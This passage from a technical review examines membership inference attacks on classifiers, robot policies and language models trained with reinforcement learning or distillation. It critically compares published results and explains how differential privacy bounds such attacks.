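Two attacks from 2026 make a change and measure how the network responds. LeakBoost, by Taub and colleagues, changes the input. It adjusts random noise until the network's activations resemble those for the candidate image. The attacker then passes the resulting image to GLiR, an existing attack that checks whether an image's gradient is more like a member's or a non-member's.

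Taub and colleagues compared LeakBoost with four earlier attacks that also use weight access, including GLiR without the new image. These are the shares of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Target network | CIFAR-10, best earlier attack | CIFAR-10, LeakBoost | CIFAR-100, best earlier attack | CIFAR-100, LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 (a small transformer) | 0.14% | 2.39% | 0.18% | 1.42% |
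| AlexNet | 0.13% | 3.05% | 0.18% | 3.38% |
| DenseNet | 0.15% | 0.37% | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 0.28% |

Random guessing would find 0.1%, so the earlier attacks were barely better than chance. LeakBoost was much better on two of the networks and made little difference on the others. The comparison doesn't show that weight access beats the best attack without it, because it leaves out LiRA. LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members from outputs alone, though on a different network and with many reference models. Taub and colleagues also chose LeakBoost's settings using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members of the target, which an outsider would rarely have.

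LeakBoost might suit robot policies that take camera images. It looks less promising for the sepsis policy, whose input is only 17 numbers. The activations of 256 units in its first layer would probably determine those numbers almost exactly, so a thorough search would just recover the patient's real state.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead. The attacker gives a language model a question and measures the loss on the answer's first token, the raw score the model gives that token, and the position of the last layer's activations along one random direction. They then take a single gradient step that makes the answer less likely, repeat the three measurements, and record how far the activations moved. A simple classifier combines the seven numbers.

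Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the members, and the attack's AUC on these models was between 0.90 and 0.9998. The best of six rival attacks scored between 0.82 and 0.90. These figures are probably too high, because the non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions paired with plausible wrong answers. A model may well assign a wrong answer a low probability whether or not it trained on the right one, so the attack could succeed partly by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Each test set also had only about 100 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

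Most of the signal came from the unaltered model, including its activations, and the gradient step added little. When Ranjan and colleagues left out everything measured after that step, the AUC on one of the datasets was still between 0.95 and 0.99, compared with 0.96 to nearly 1 for the full attack.

### Activations after reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on fixed answers favours such attacks. *From Representation to Readout* compares this kind of fine-tuning with RLVR, using two quantities measured in each layer of a language model. *Decodable information* is how well a simple linear classifier can predict the next token of a reference solution from the layer's activations. *Used information* is how well the model's own output layer predicts that token from the same activations. If training raises either quantity more for members than for non-members, the activations contain a membership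 signal.

The RLVR training list of 640 mathematics questions included 64 member questions, and another 64 were held out. A comparison run trained the same model on the reference solutions with supervised fine-tuning, using the member questions as often as RLVR did.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of an attack using the loss on the reference solution | 0.908 | 0.494 |
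| Extra decodable information for members, deep layers | +0.042 nats | +0.002 nats |
| Extra used information for members, deep layers | +0.182 nats | +0.028 nats |

RLVR raised the model's loss on the members' reference solutions by 0.56 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). But it raised the loss on the non-members' solutions by almost exactly the same amount, so the change in loss did not distinguish members from non-members. The gap in accuracy between member and non-member questions did widen. Sampling answers, which doesn't require the weights, revealed more about membership here than these readings of the activations.

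That may be because the activations came from reference solutions that the reward never used. Activations recorded while the model writes its own answers might reveal more. The paper also cites LARA (Gwak and colleagues, 2026), a method that analyses a model's layers to detect benchmark questions used in reinforcement learning.

### A policy gradient worked by hand

A policy with a single weight shows what a gradient contains. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $ws$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $w = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. In state $s = 2$, the mean action is 1. For a recorded action $a$, the gradient of the log-probability is

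$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{(a - ws)\,s}{\sigma^2}.$$

A recorded action of 1.05 gives $0.05 \times 2 / 0.01 = 10$, and a recorded action of 1.20 gives $0.20 \times 2 / 0.01 = 40$. The second action is further from the policy's usual action, so training on it would change $w$ more.

Someone who knew the state, the recorded action, the policy's mean and spread, and that the mean is proportional to the state could calculate both numbers without reading $w$. The gradient therefore adds no information here beyond the policy's action probabilities.

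The step used in G-Drift does not either. With a step size of 0.001, making the first action less likely lowers $w$ to 0.49 and the mean action by 0.02. Doing the same for the second action lowers $w$ to 0.46 and the mean action by 0.08. The second shift is four times the first, which already follows from the gradients of 10 and 40.

The example also shows that members need not have small gradients. Suppose the training data contains only two actions, 0.95 and 1.05, both recorded in state 2. Their gradients are −10 and 10, which cancel, so training no longer changes the policy. A large network can fit records more closely than this if their states differ, which is why the idea works better on a classifier with millions of weights.

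For a neural-network policy with one action dimension and a fixed spread, the gradient splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2}\;\nabla_\theta\, \mu(s).$$

The fraction depends only on the recorded action and the policy's output. The other part, $\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)$, shows how each weight affects the mean action in that state and does not depend on the recorded action. An attacker generally can't get it without the weights. Two actions recorded in the same state therefore give gradients that differ only in size and sign. Gradients might help to show whether the policy trained on a particular *state*, but they give the attacker no more information about the recorded action than its probability does.

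Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between membership and a small gradient. A member with an advantage near zero hardly affects the weights, and an actor trained only against a critic never fits the recorded action. For such an actor, an attacker with both the actor and the critic could compute the gradient of $Q(s, \pi(s))$ for a candidate state and check whether it is unusually small.

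Nasr, Taub, Ranjan and their colleagues tested their gradient attacks only on classifiers and fine-tuned language models. In *TrajDeleter*, Gong and colleagues tested agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, but they used value estimates, not gradients. None of them measured how well a gradient attack identifies the training records of a reinforcement learning policy. A useful experiment would be to attack the same offline policy with and without its gradients, using the same reference models and a low false-positive rate.

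### Values and temporal-difference errors

An attacker who has a critic as well as an actor can combine several simpler measurements. The actor gives the probability of each recorded action. The critic gives the value of that action, $Q(s,a)$, and of the action the policy would choose instead, $Q(s,\pi(s))$. With a complete transition, the attacker can also calculate the *temporal-difference (TD) error*,

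$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')) - Q(s,a).$$

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, minus the critic's value for the recorded action. It resembles the Bellman error, but uses the policy's next action instead of the highest-valued one. With a reward of 0, $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.50 for the recorded action and 0.60 for the policy's next action, the TD error is $0.99 \times 0.60 - 0.50 = 0.094$. Training shrinks these errors on recorded transitions, so a small error might seem to be good evidence of membership.

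Gong and colleagues found that the TD error mostly reflected which policy had collected a trajectory, not whether the trajectory had been used in training. They trained agents on a full dataset, retrained others without 10% to 20% of the trajectories, and compared TD errors on trajectories that had and had not been in training. When the same policy had collected both groups, the average errors were almost identical. For conservative Q-learning, the method behind the sepsis policy, the difference on the one-legged Hopper was 0.0. But when an expert policy had collected the removed trajectories and a half-trained policy the rest, the average difference on Hopper was between 38 and 151.

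An average can still hide a signal in particular trajectories, and this comparison didn't correct for some transitions being easier to predict than others. It is therefore stronger evidence against a simple threshold on the TD error than against every attack that uses the TD error. Gong and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Yang and Topcu on a value-based membership attack against actor-critic methods.

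### The membership test in TrajDeleter

Gong and colleagues instead compare an agent's values with those of shadow agents on the same trajectory. They designed this test, TrajAuditor, to check whether an agent still shows the influence of trajectories that its developer tried to remove. It works in four steps:

1. The tester takes the original agent, which trained on the full dataset, and makes five shadow agents by fine-tuning it and its value function on the same data. This takes 5,000 steps each, compared with a million for the original training.
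2. The tester runs each shadow agent on the trajectory's states, adding slight random noise in four separate rounds. Each run gives a list of values, $Q(s_t, \pi(s_t))$, so there are 20 lists in total.
3. The tester makes the same kind of list for the agent under test, using that agent's own policy and value function.
4. The tester averages the 20 lists and measures how far each list is from the average. If the tested agent's distance is an outlier, the tester concludes that the agent did not train on the trajectory.

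The distance measure and the outlier test come from ORL-Auditor.

Gong and colleagues tried the test on three simulated robots and six offline training methods, after removing between 1% and 15% of the trajectories and retraining from scratch. On average, precision was 98.9% and the test found 80.3% of members. It was less reliable for some agents. With one training method on Hopper, it found only 54% of members when 1% of the data had been removed. Gong and colleagues suggest that offline methods often overestimate values, which could make members look like non-members.

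The precision figure is hard to interpret because calling every trajectory a member would give 99% precision on a dataset with 1% of its trajectories removed. TrajAuditor rarely flagged the removed trajectories, even though the same policy had collected both groups, and this is stronger evidence that it works.

TrajAuditor may succeed where the TD error failed because it compares several agents on the same trajectory, much as LiRA compares several models on the same picture. When Gong and colleagues trained the shadow agents from scratch and left out the noise, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members found, fell by only 0.08 from about 0.88. The main benefit of fine-tuning an existing agent was therefore that it took 97.8% less time.

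Because TrajAuditor needs the original agent, Gong and colleagues say it is "not a type of MIA" (membership inference attack). It suits a developer checking a deletion. If a company released a Q-network like the sepsis policy, a hospital that suspected the company of using its data could read the network's values directly, but would have to train shadow agents on its own patients' records. Any difference in values might come from the other patients in the company's data rather than from the trajectory in question.

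## Actions compared with probabilities in robots and language models

Researchers have compared attacks that use actions with attacks that use probabilities much more thoroughly than they have compared either with attacks that use gradients. The comparisons cover current robot policies and language models, and anyone who downloads the weights could run every attack tested. However, the robot policies learned by imitation, and only some of the language models learned from a reward.

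### Robots that copy demonstrations

*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* tests three robot models, OpenVLA, π0-fast and π0.5, on four sets of demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. For each set, half of the demonstrations were used for fine-tuning and the other half served as non-members. The models were fine-tuned by behaviour cloning, which means they were trained to match the recorded movements, without any reward. Theory about classifiers applies best to this kind of training.

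Training also repeated the demonstrations many times. One OpenVLA run made 25,000 updates of 128 transitions each on 216 demonstrations. If a demonstration lasts 150 steps, that is about 100 passes over every transition.

The attacks on single transitions use three main scores. *Likelihood* is the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded movement. *Confidence* is the average log-probability of the model's top choices as it generates its own movement. *Action error* is the distance between the generated movement and the recorded one. These are the averages over the four sets:

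| Score | What the attacker needs | π0-fast, AUC | π0-fast, TPR at 0.1% FPR | OpenVLA, AUC | OpenVLA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Probabilities and the recorded movement | 0.9998 | 95% | 0.8086 | 5% |
| Confidence | Probabilities | 0.68 | 3% | 0.8421 | 6% |
| Action error | The generated and recorded movements | 0.9731 | 29% | 0.9233 | 58% |

Probabilities gave a much better attack than actions on π0-fast, especially at the strict threshold, but actions gave the better attack on OpenVLA. Average likelihood was a poor way to use OpenVLA's probabilities. They contain at least as much information as its actions, since anyone who can read them can also let the model generate a movement and measure the error.

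The likely reason is how OpenVLA represents movements. It divides the range of each movement into bins and treats each bin as a token. Likelihood depends only on the probability of the recorded bin, not on how far away the model's other choices are. Suppose 200 bins cover movements from −1 to 1, so each is 0.01 wide, and the model gives the recorded bin a 30% probability for both a member and a non-member. If the model's top choice is one bin away for the member and 20 bins away for the non-member, its movements are off by 0.01 and 0.20 respectively, even though the likelihoods are the same.

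A test with different numbers of bins fits this explanation. As the number rose from 64 to 512, the AUC of the likelihood attack fell from 0.91 to 0.76, while that of the action-error attack stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. With finer bins, more near misses land in a different bin from the recorded movement. The test covered only OpenVLA, so it doesn't show why likelihood worked almost perfectly on π0-fast, which converts movements into tokens differently and was trained with different settings.

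The third model, π0.5, has no token probabilities of this kind because it generates a movement by gradually refining random noise. The attack instead used the model's training loss on the recorded movement, which an ordinary interface would not return. Using this loss gave an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for action error. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both methods found about 6% of members.

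Attacks on whole trajectories did far better. These are the average AUCs:

| Score over the trajectory | π0-fast | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or training loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Action error | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Curvature | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The first two rows average the score over every step of a demonstration, which cancels much of the noise. If OpenVLA's likelihood scores followed bell curves and the steps were independent, averaging about 18 steps would raise the AUC from 0.81 to 0.9999. Real steps are not independent, but a demonstration has many more than 18.

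An attacker can compute smoothness and curvature without the recorded movements. Smoothness measures how little the generated movement changes from one step to the next, and curvature measures how much that change varies. Movements of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 rise by 0.02 each time, so their curvature is zero. Movements of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.10 rise by 0.06 and then fall by 0.06, which gives a curvature of 0.12. The attacker expects a model to move more steadily through a demonstration it has trained on. These measures worked almost perfectly on OpenVLA but poorly on the other two models, so the expected pattern is not a general property of robot policies.

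The 100 non-member trajectories are too few to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The tests on transitions have a similar weakness. They used 10,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.1% means ten false positives, but those transitions came from only about 200 held-out demonstrations, and all ten false positives could come from the same demonstration.

The leak appeared early in training. On one set of demonstrations, an attack using OpenVLA's action error reached an AUC of 0.80 after 1,000 updates and 0.91 after 3,000, then levelled off at about 0.92 to 0.93. Adding noise to the movements reduced the leak but also sharply reduced the robot's success at its tasks.

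Policies trained to imitate recorded movements are probably among the easiest to attack, because training repeatedly moved their outputs towards the same movements that the attacker checks. For an actor trained only against a critic, a small difference between its action and the recorded one would be much weaker evidence of membership.

### Why a training prompt leaves two traces

In RLVR, the attacker has no recorded action to check. *From Representation to Readout* reports that, after RLVR, the likelihood of a reference solution distinguished members from non-members no better than chance. Liu and colleagues instead use two traces, a change in success rate and a drift from the pre-RL checkpoint, and both follow from the GRPO update. For each token of a sampled answer, the update weights the gradient of the token's log-probability in proportion to $\hat{A} + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta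 - 1)$, where $\hat{A}$ is the answer's advantage.

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the group of sampled answers is large. The average reward is then $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

As a simplification, let one adjustable number $u$ control success on this prompt, with $p = \sigma(u)$. A small increase in $u$ raises the log-probability of a correct answer at the rate $1-p$ and lowers that of a wrong answer at the rate $p$. Averaged over correct and wrong answers, the push on $u$ is

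$$p\,(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\,p\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Training always pushes the model towards more success, which produces the first trace. The push is strongest when the model solves the prompt half the time, where its strength is 0.5. It disappears when the model always succeeds or always fails, so those prompts should be the hardest to detect as training data.

The second trace is the drift these pushes cause in the model's wording and method. The term with $\beta$ is meant to hold the model near its pre-RL checkpoint, but Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001. If a token's probability has doubled, the term is $0.001 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.0005$, while a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 when the model solves the prompt a quarter of the time. The term therefore barely resists the drift. DAPO, the other algorithm they tested, omits it. Drift can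 also reveal changes that don't affect the success rate, for example when the model solves a prompt as often as before but now nearly always uses the same method.

Neither trace proves membership. Training on some mathematics problems improves the model on others, so non-members also show higher success and some drift. The attacker has to judge whether the change on one prompt is unusually large.

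### What DIBA measures

Liu and colleagues call their attack Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA). It works like this:

1. The auditor samples eight answers to the prompt from the released model and eight from the pre-RL checkpoint.
2. A program checks the answers, which gives a success rate for each model.
3. For every token in the released model's answers, the auditor calculates $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ft}}$, the token's probability under the pre-RL checkpoint divided by its probability under the released model. The divergence is the average of $r - \log r - 1$.
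4. The auditor also measures how much more likely each answer is under the released model than under the checkpoint, once as it stands and once divided by the answer's compressed length.
5. A classifier trained on known members and non-members combines these five numbers into one score.

If the released model gives a token twice its earlier probability, $r$ is 0.5 and the divergence is $0.5 + 0.693 - 1 \approx 0.19$. If it gives the token half its earlier probability, $r$ is 2 and the divergence is $2 - 0.693 - 1 \approx 0.31$. If the probability is unchanged, the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out, as these two would in the plain log-ratio of step 4.

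DIBA doesn't strictly require the released model's weights. That model generates the answers, so an interface that returned the probabilities of the generated tokens would be enough. The auditor would need to run only the pre-RL checkpoint themselves.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 60 passes over a set of competition mathematics problems. DIBA's AUC was 0.71 and 0.75 after GRPO, and 0.84 and 0.82 after DAPO. The best of the older attacks, which score how well the model predicts a text, reached 0.65. DIBA was near chance early in training and improved as the model's success rate on training problems rose further above its rate on held-out ones.

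They also divided the prompts by success rate and trained a separate classifier for each group. A prompt was "already mastered" if all eight answers from both models were right, "never learned" if all were wrong, and "actively learned" otherwise:

| Prompts | GRPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 3B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Never learned | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
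| Actively learned | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

About half of the prompts were actively learned. The AUCs mostly fit the calculation above, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other groups. By definition, every prompt in those groups has the same success rates, so two of DIBA's five features can't help there.

The never-learned prompts did leave some trace under GRPO, possibly because the model could sometimes answer some of them correctly. Eight wrong answers don't rule this out, since a model with a true success rate of 5% would get all eight wrong 66% of the time. Training sampled 16 answers per prompt in each of 60 passes, so at that rate about 48 answers per prompt would have been correct and reinforced.

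DIBA's false positives tended to be fairly easy prompts that the model already handled well before RLVR and even better afterwards. Success rates on these prompts looked like those on members, although drift was usually moderate.

### How much precision the probabilities add

At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA found 7% to 15% of members, while none of the older attacks found more than 2%. But the test set had only 508 prompts. If half were non-members, a single false positive would give a rate of 0.4%, so the reported figure is the share of members found with no false positives. Finding no false positives among 254 non-members is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. If 1% of candidates were members, an attack that found 15.4% of the members would have a precision of 61% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only about 11% at 1.2%.

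The evidence on what probabilities contribute is mixed. The released model's success rate was the best single feature by AUC, but it identified almost no members at the strict threshold, where divergence was the best single feature. Liu and colleagues also removed the features one after another, apparently for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. Removing all three probability-based features lowered the TPR only from 15.4% to 11.4%. Removing the pre-RL success rate as well lowered it to zero, so the pre-RL checkpoint mattered more than the probabilities in that test.

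A text-only version of DIBA, which estimated the missing probabilities with substitute models, did worse. With substitutes trained with GRPO, it found under 1% of members at the strict threshold, while substitutes trained with DAPO gave results clearly above chance. The GRPO result is odd because an auditor who sees only text can still calculate both success rates. Poor probability estimates may have misled the classifier, in which case leaving them out would have been better.

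The main results rely on a classifier trained on known members of the attacked model's training data, which is a further problem for an outside auditor. When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on other models instead, it worked reasonably well between the two model sizes but much less well between GRPO and DAPO, especially at the strict threshold. Stronger regularisation during RLVR reduced detection substantially in only one case, where the model had also largely stopped learning.

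### Answers that become too similar

Policy collapse offers a way to detect membership without a pre-RL checkpoint. RLVR rewards whatever already works, so the model's answers to a training prompt tend to settle into a few patterns. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for this in the model's *entropy*, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token:

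$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 99% to 1% choice has an entropy of 0.06. Low entropy alone is poor evidence of membership, because RLVR also makes the model more certain on prompts it never trained on. The Self-Critique attack therefore prompts the model to solve a problem, then shows it that answer and requests a different solution. If the entropy rises and falls in the same places both times, the model is probably stuck on one line of reasoning, which is treated as a sign of membership.

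The average AUC over four sets of problems was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another. Tao and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it needs token probabilities. Those of the three most likely tokens at each step are nearly enough. Two of the four sets came from the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and each contained only 15 members and 15 non-members. An AUC of 0.72 on so few problems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

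*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) detects the same collapse from text alone. The attack samples 32 answers and measures the *edit distance* between each pair, meaning the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. It then takes each answer's distance to its closest match and averages the ten smallest. A low average suggests membership. The attack needs many samples and works better when the model samples words more randomly, so it would be useless against a deterministic policy like the sepsis one.

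They also tracked the collapse during training by counting short pieces of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a prompt. After 50 steps, the counts were almost equal, at 856 for training prompts and 840 for unseen prompts. After 200 steps, they had risen to 4,673 and 3,476. Answers to both kinds of prompt became more repetitive, but the increase was larger for training prompts.

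The attack's average AUC over eight models was 0.70. Four of the models were public, and their members came from the models' training lists, while the non-members came from other collections, including competition problems. Harder problems may well produce more varied answers whether or not they were in the training data, so these results could partly reflect difficulty. For the other four models, members and non-members were logic puzzles of the same type, and the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, averaging 0.68. These results are better evidence of a real signal, though still a fairly weak one.

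Rewording the training problems barely affected the attack, whose AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71 on one model. This helps owners when a developer has lightly rewritten their problems, but it also means the attack can't distinguish training on an exact problem from training on a close variant.

Tao and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for Self-Critique, but Zhang, Yue and colleagues measured 0.43 to 0.54 on the same two kinds of logic puzzle with the same two base models. Differences in training may explain the gap, but Self-Critique needs independent testing before anyone relies on it.

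### Rankings of answers

When the private data are rankings, the attacker has two fixed texts to score. PREMIA, the attack of Feng and colleagues, compares their probabilities under the released model and the model it started from. Let $\rho_w$ be the preferred answer's probability under the released model divided by its probability under the starting model, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Liu and colleagues give the score for a whole preference triple as

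$$\rho_w - \rho_l.$$

If training doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the probability of the rejected one, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. Unlike DIBA, PREMIA needs the model's probabilities for texts that the attacker supplies, so an interface that returns probabilities only for the model's own output isn't enough. In practice, the attack therefore suits someone with the weights.

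The score closely follows what DPO trains. DPO's loss on a triple is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log(\rho_w/\rho_l)\big).$$

The loss starts at 0.693, when both ratios are 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the changes in the example lower it to 0.626, and a wider gap would lower it further. PPO never trains the policy on these two answers, which is consistent with the near-chance result for triples under PPO on the Stack Exchange data.

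Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO overfits more than PPO. Their upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best possible reward is tighter for DPO than for PPO on the preference data, but looser on new data. This is suggestive at best, because a looser bound doesn't mean a larger shortfall. The argument also leaves out the term that keeps the policy near its starting point, and relies on the same exponential distribution of weights that Suri and colleagues reject for ordinary training.

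### Learning from a teacher's feedback

*Leaky Students* provides the cleanest comparison between probabilities and text, testing both on the same 15 models. These models learned by *on-policy distillation*. As in RLVR, a student model writes its own answers, but a teacher model's probabilities for each token replace the reward. The teacher's input also included a reference answer that the student never received. A record is a prompt with its reference answer, such as a case description and a doctor's confidential notes.

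The attack, called Leaky, compares the student with eight reference models, token by token, on eight fresh answers. On one mathematics model, the student's loss on the reference answer gave an AUC of 0.52, and its average loss on the fresh answers gave 0.50. Averaging hid the evidence, which was in a small minority of tokens. Only 7% of tokens were more likely under the student than under every reference model, but about 83% of those with the largest gap came from members.

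Someone who sees only text can't measure the gap directly. The text-only version of Leaky gives the student the beginning of an answer and checks whether the next token it produces matches the original. These are the averages for each subject:

| Subject | AUC, probabilities | AUC, text only | TPR at 1% FPR, probabilities | TPR at 1% FPR, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.78 | 45% | 24% |
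| Medical questions | 0.87 | 0.75 | 50% | 26% |
| Programming | 0.86 | 0.72 | 44% | 22% |

Without the probabilities, the attack found roughly half as many members. The test had 512 non-members, so a 1% false positive rate means about five false positives, which makes the measurement rough but usable. The text-only attack is also slow, since a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 queries. A developer could notice so many queries on a hosted service, but not when the attacker runs the downloaded weights.

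DIBA did poorly on these models, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62. It compares the student only with the model it started from, so its scores mix the candidate's effect with everything else the student learned. Leaky can subtract most of that other learning because its reference models learned the same subject from other records. Differentially private fine-tuning brought Leaky close to chance on the one student model that received it.

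Leaky's reference models need data similar to the student's training data. When the reference models for the mathematics tests were trained on a different mathematics dataset, the average AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Lacking comparable data could therefore hinder an outsider as much as lacking probabilities.

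## Differential privacy when the weights are released

Outsiders today may lack the comparable records they need for an attack, but a developer can't recall published weights if someone later finds better data or invents a better attack. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the weights, and this limit holds whatever the attacker knows. It requires adding noise during training, which has so far made policies trained by reinforcement learning perform much worse unless the dataset is very large or the guarantee is weak.

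### What the guarantee rules out

Let $M(D)$ be the weights that a randomised training algorithm $M$ produces from a dataset $D$. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $E$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Epsilon limits how far one record can change the probability of any result, and delta allows for a small exception.

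A membership attack flags the candidate for some weights and not for others. Let $E$ be the weights that lead to a flag, and suppose that $D$ contains the candidate and $D'$ doesn't. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

The definition covers every set $E$, so the bound holds whether the attack uses a loss threshold, gradients or a method not yet invented. Sablayrolles and colleagues add that the usual definition already assumes an attacker who has the weights and knows every other training record. The inverse Hessian attack needs exactly that knowledge, so the bound covers it too.

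These are the limits when delta is negligible:

| Epsilon | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest probability that a flagged candidate is a member, if 1% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No limit | 97% |

At an epsilon of 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the formula limits the TPR to 298%, which excludes nothing. Applying the definition in the other direction rules out only a TPR above 99.97%. At this false-positive rate, the formula stops limiting the TPR once epsilon passes 6.9, though an attack may still fail.

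Sablayrolles and colleagues give a simpler rule that applies when delta is zero, under which the probability the attacker assigns to membership can rise by at most $\varepsilon/4$. They suggest that an epsilon of 0.01 would be sufficient, which is far stricter than any achieved with the neural-network policies below.

The parameter $\delta$ has to be much smaller than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training records, because an algorithm that published one of those records at random would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

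The guarantee also holds after later use of the weights. If someone compresses them, fine-tunes them on other data or uses them to train another policy, the result is still private because it depends on the original records only through weights that were already private. This stops being true if the developer uses the original records again. A second policy trained on the same patients has its own epsilon, which is added to the first.

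### Private gradient descent

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each update works like this:

1. Put each record in the batch with probability $q$, independently of the others.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. This is called clipping.
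3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the update to a running total.

If $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays the same. No record can then change the sum by more than 1.

The added noise hides the influence that a training example still has after clipping. One private language model in *Leaky Students* used a clipping norm of $C = 1$ and a noise multiplier of $\sigma \approx 0.7$. Suppose an attacker could see one of its updates, knew every other gradient in the batch, and looked only in the direction of the candidate's gradient. The candidate would shift the sum by at most 1, while the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the attacker's AUC could be at most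 about 0.84. Evidence builds up over many updates, but the attacker doesn't know which batches contained the candidate.

To add up the costs, *PrivORL* uses a related measure called Rényi differential privacy. Each update has a cost $\gamma_i$ that depends on $q$, $\sigma$ and an adjustable number $\alpha$. The total converts to epsilon by

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \gamma_i + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

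With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 10$ and a total Rényi privacy loss of 0.5, epsilon is about 2.0. The developer can try several values of $\alpha$ and report the smallest epsilon.

Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this calculation assumes the attacker sees the weights after every update. It therefore also covers published checkpoints, and probably overstates the risk from the final weights alone. It doesn't cover the privacy loss from decisions that the developer made by comparing trial runs on the private data. Rio and colleagues tuned their settings without including this loss in their epsilons.

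### What reinforcement learning changes

Clipping one transition at a time protects only individual transitions, and epsilon can add up over a trajectory just as it does over a patient's several hospital stays. In the simulated task Pendulum, where a motor has to keep a rod upright, a trajectory lasts 200 steps. An epsilon of 0.05 per transition limits the TPR for a single transition to 0.105% at a 0.1% FPR. But for the whole trajectory it guarantees only an epsilon of $200 \times 0.05 = 10$, which sets practically no limit on the TPR at that FPR.

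Delta grows even faster. For a group of $k$ records it becomes

$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

A delta of $10^{-6}$ per transition becomes 0.43 for the 200-step trajectory, so the guarantee would allow a TPR of 43% with no false positives. The guarantee weakens much less for a seven-day hospital stay, where an epsilon of 0.05 per day becomes 0.35.

A developer can avoid this conversion by calculating one update from each whole trajectory and clipping it, but this requires more noise. For the smallest of its three mazes, at an epsilon of 10, *PrivORL* used a $\sigma$ of 0.44 to protect transitions and 12.1 to protect trajectories. The trajectory version's larger batches averaged out some of the noise, but about 3.4 times as much remained as in the transition version. The $\sigma$ was higher partly because each batch contained about 5% of all trajectories,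 compared with about 0.01% of transitions in the other version.

Off-policy training samples the same transitions from the replay buffer many times, and each update adds to the privacy loss. Epsilon grows roughly in proportion to $q\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, where $q$ is the chance that an update samples a given record, so four times as many updates double it. The usual calculation assumes that the chance of sampling a record doesn't depend on the data. Some replay buffers violate this assumption by sampling transitions with large errors more often.

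The changing target in Q-learning does not cause this difficulty, because the critic's estimate for the next day uses weights produced by earlier private updates. Clipping and noise limit the record's contribution to the current update.

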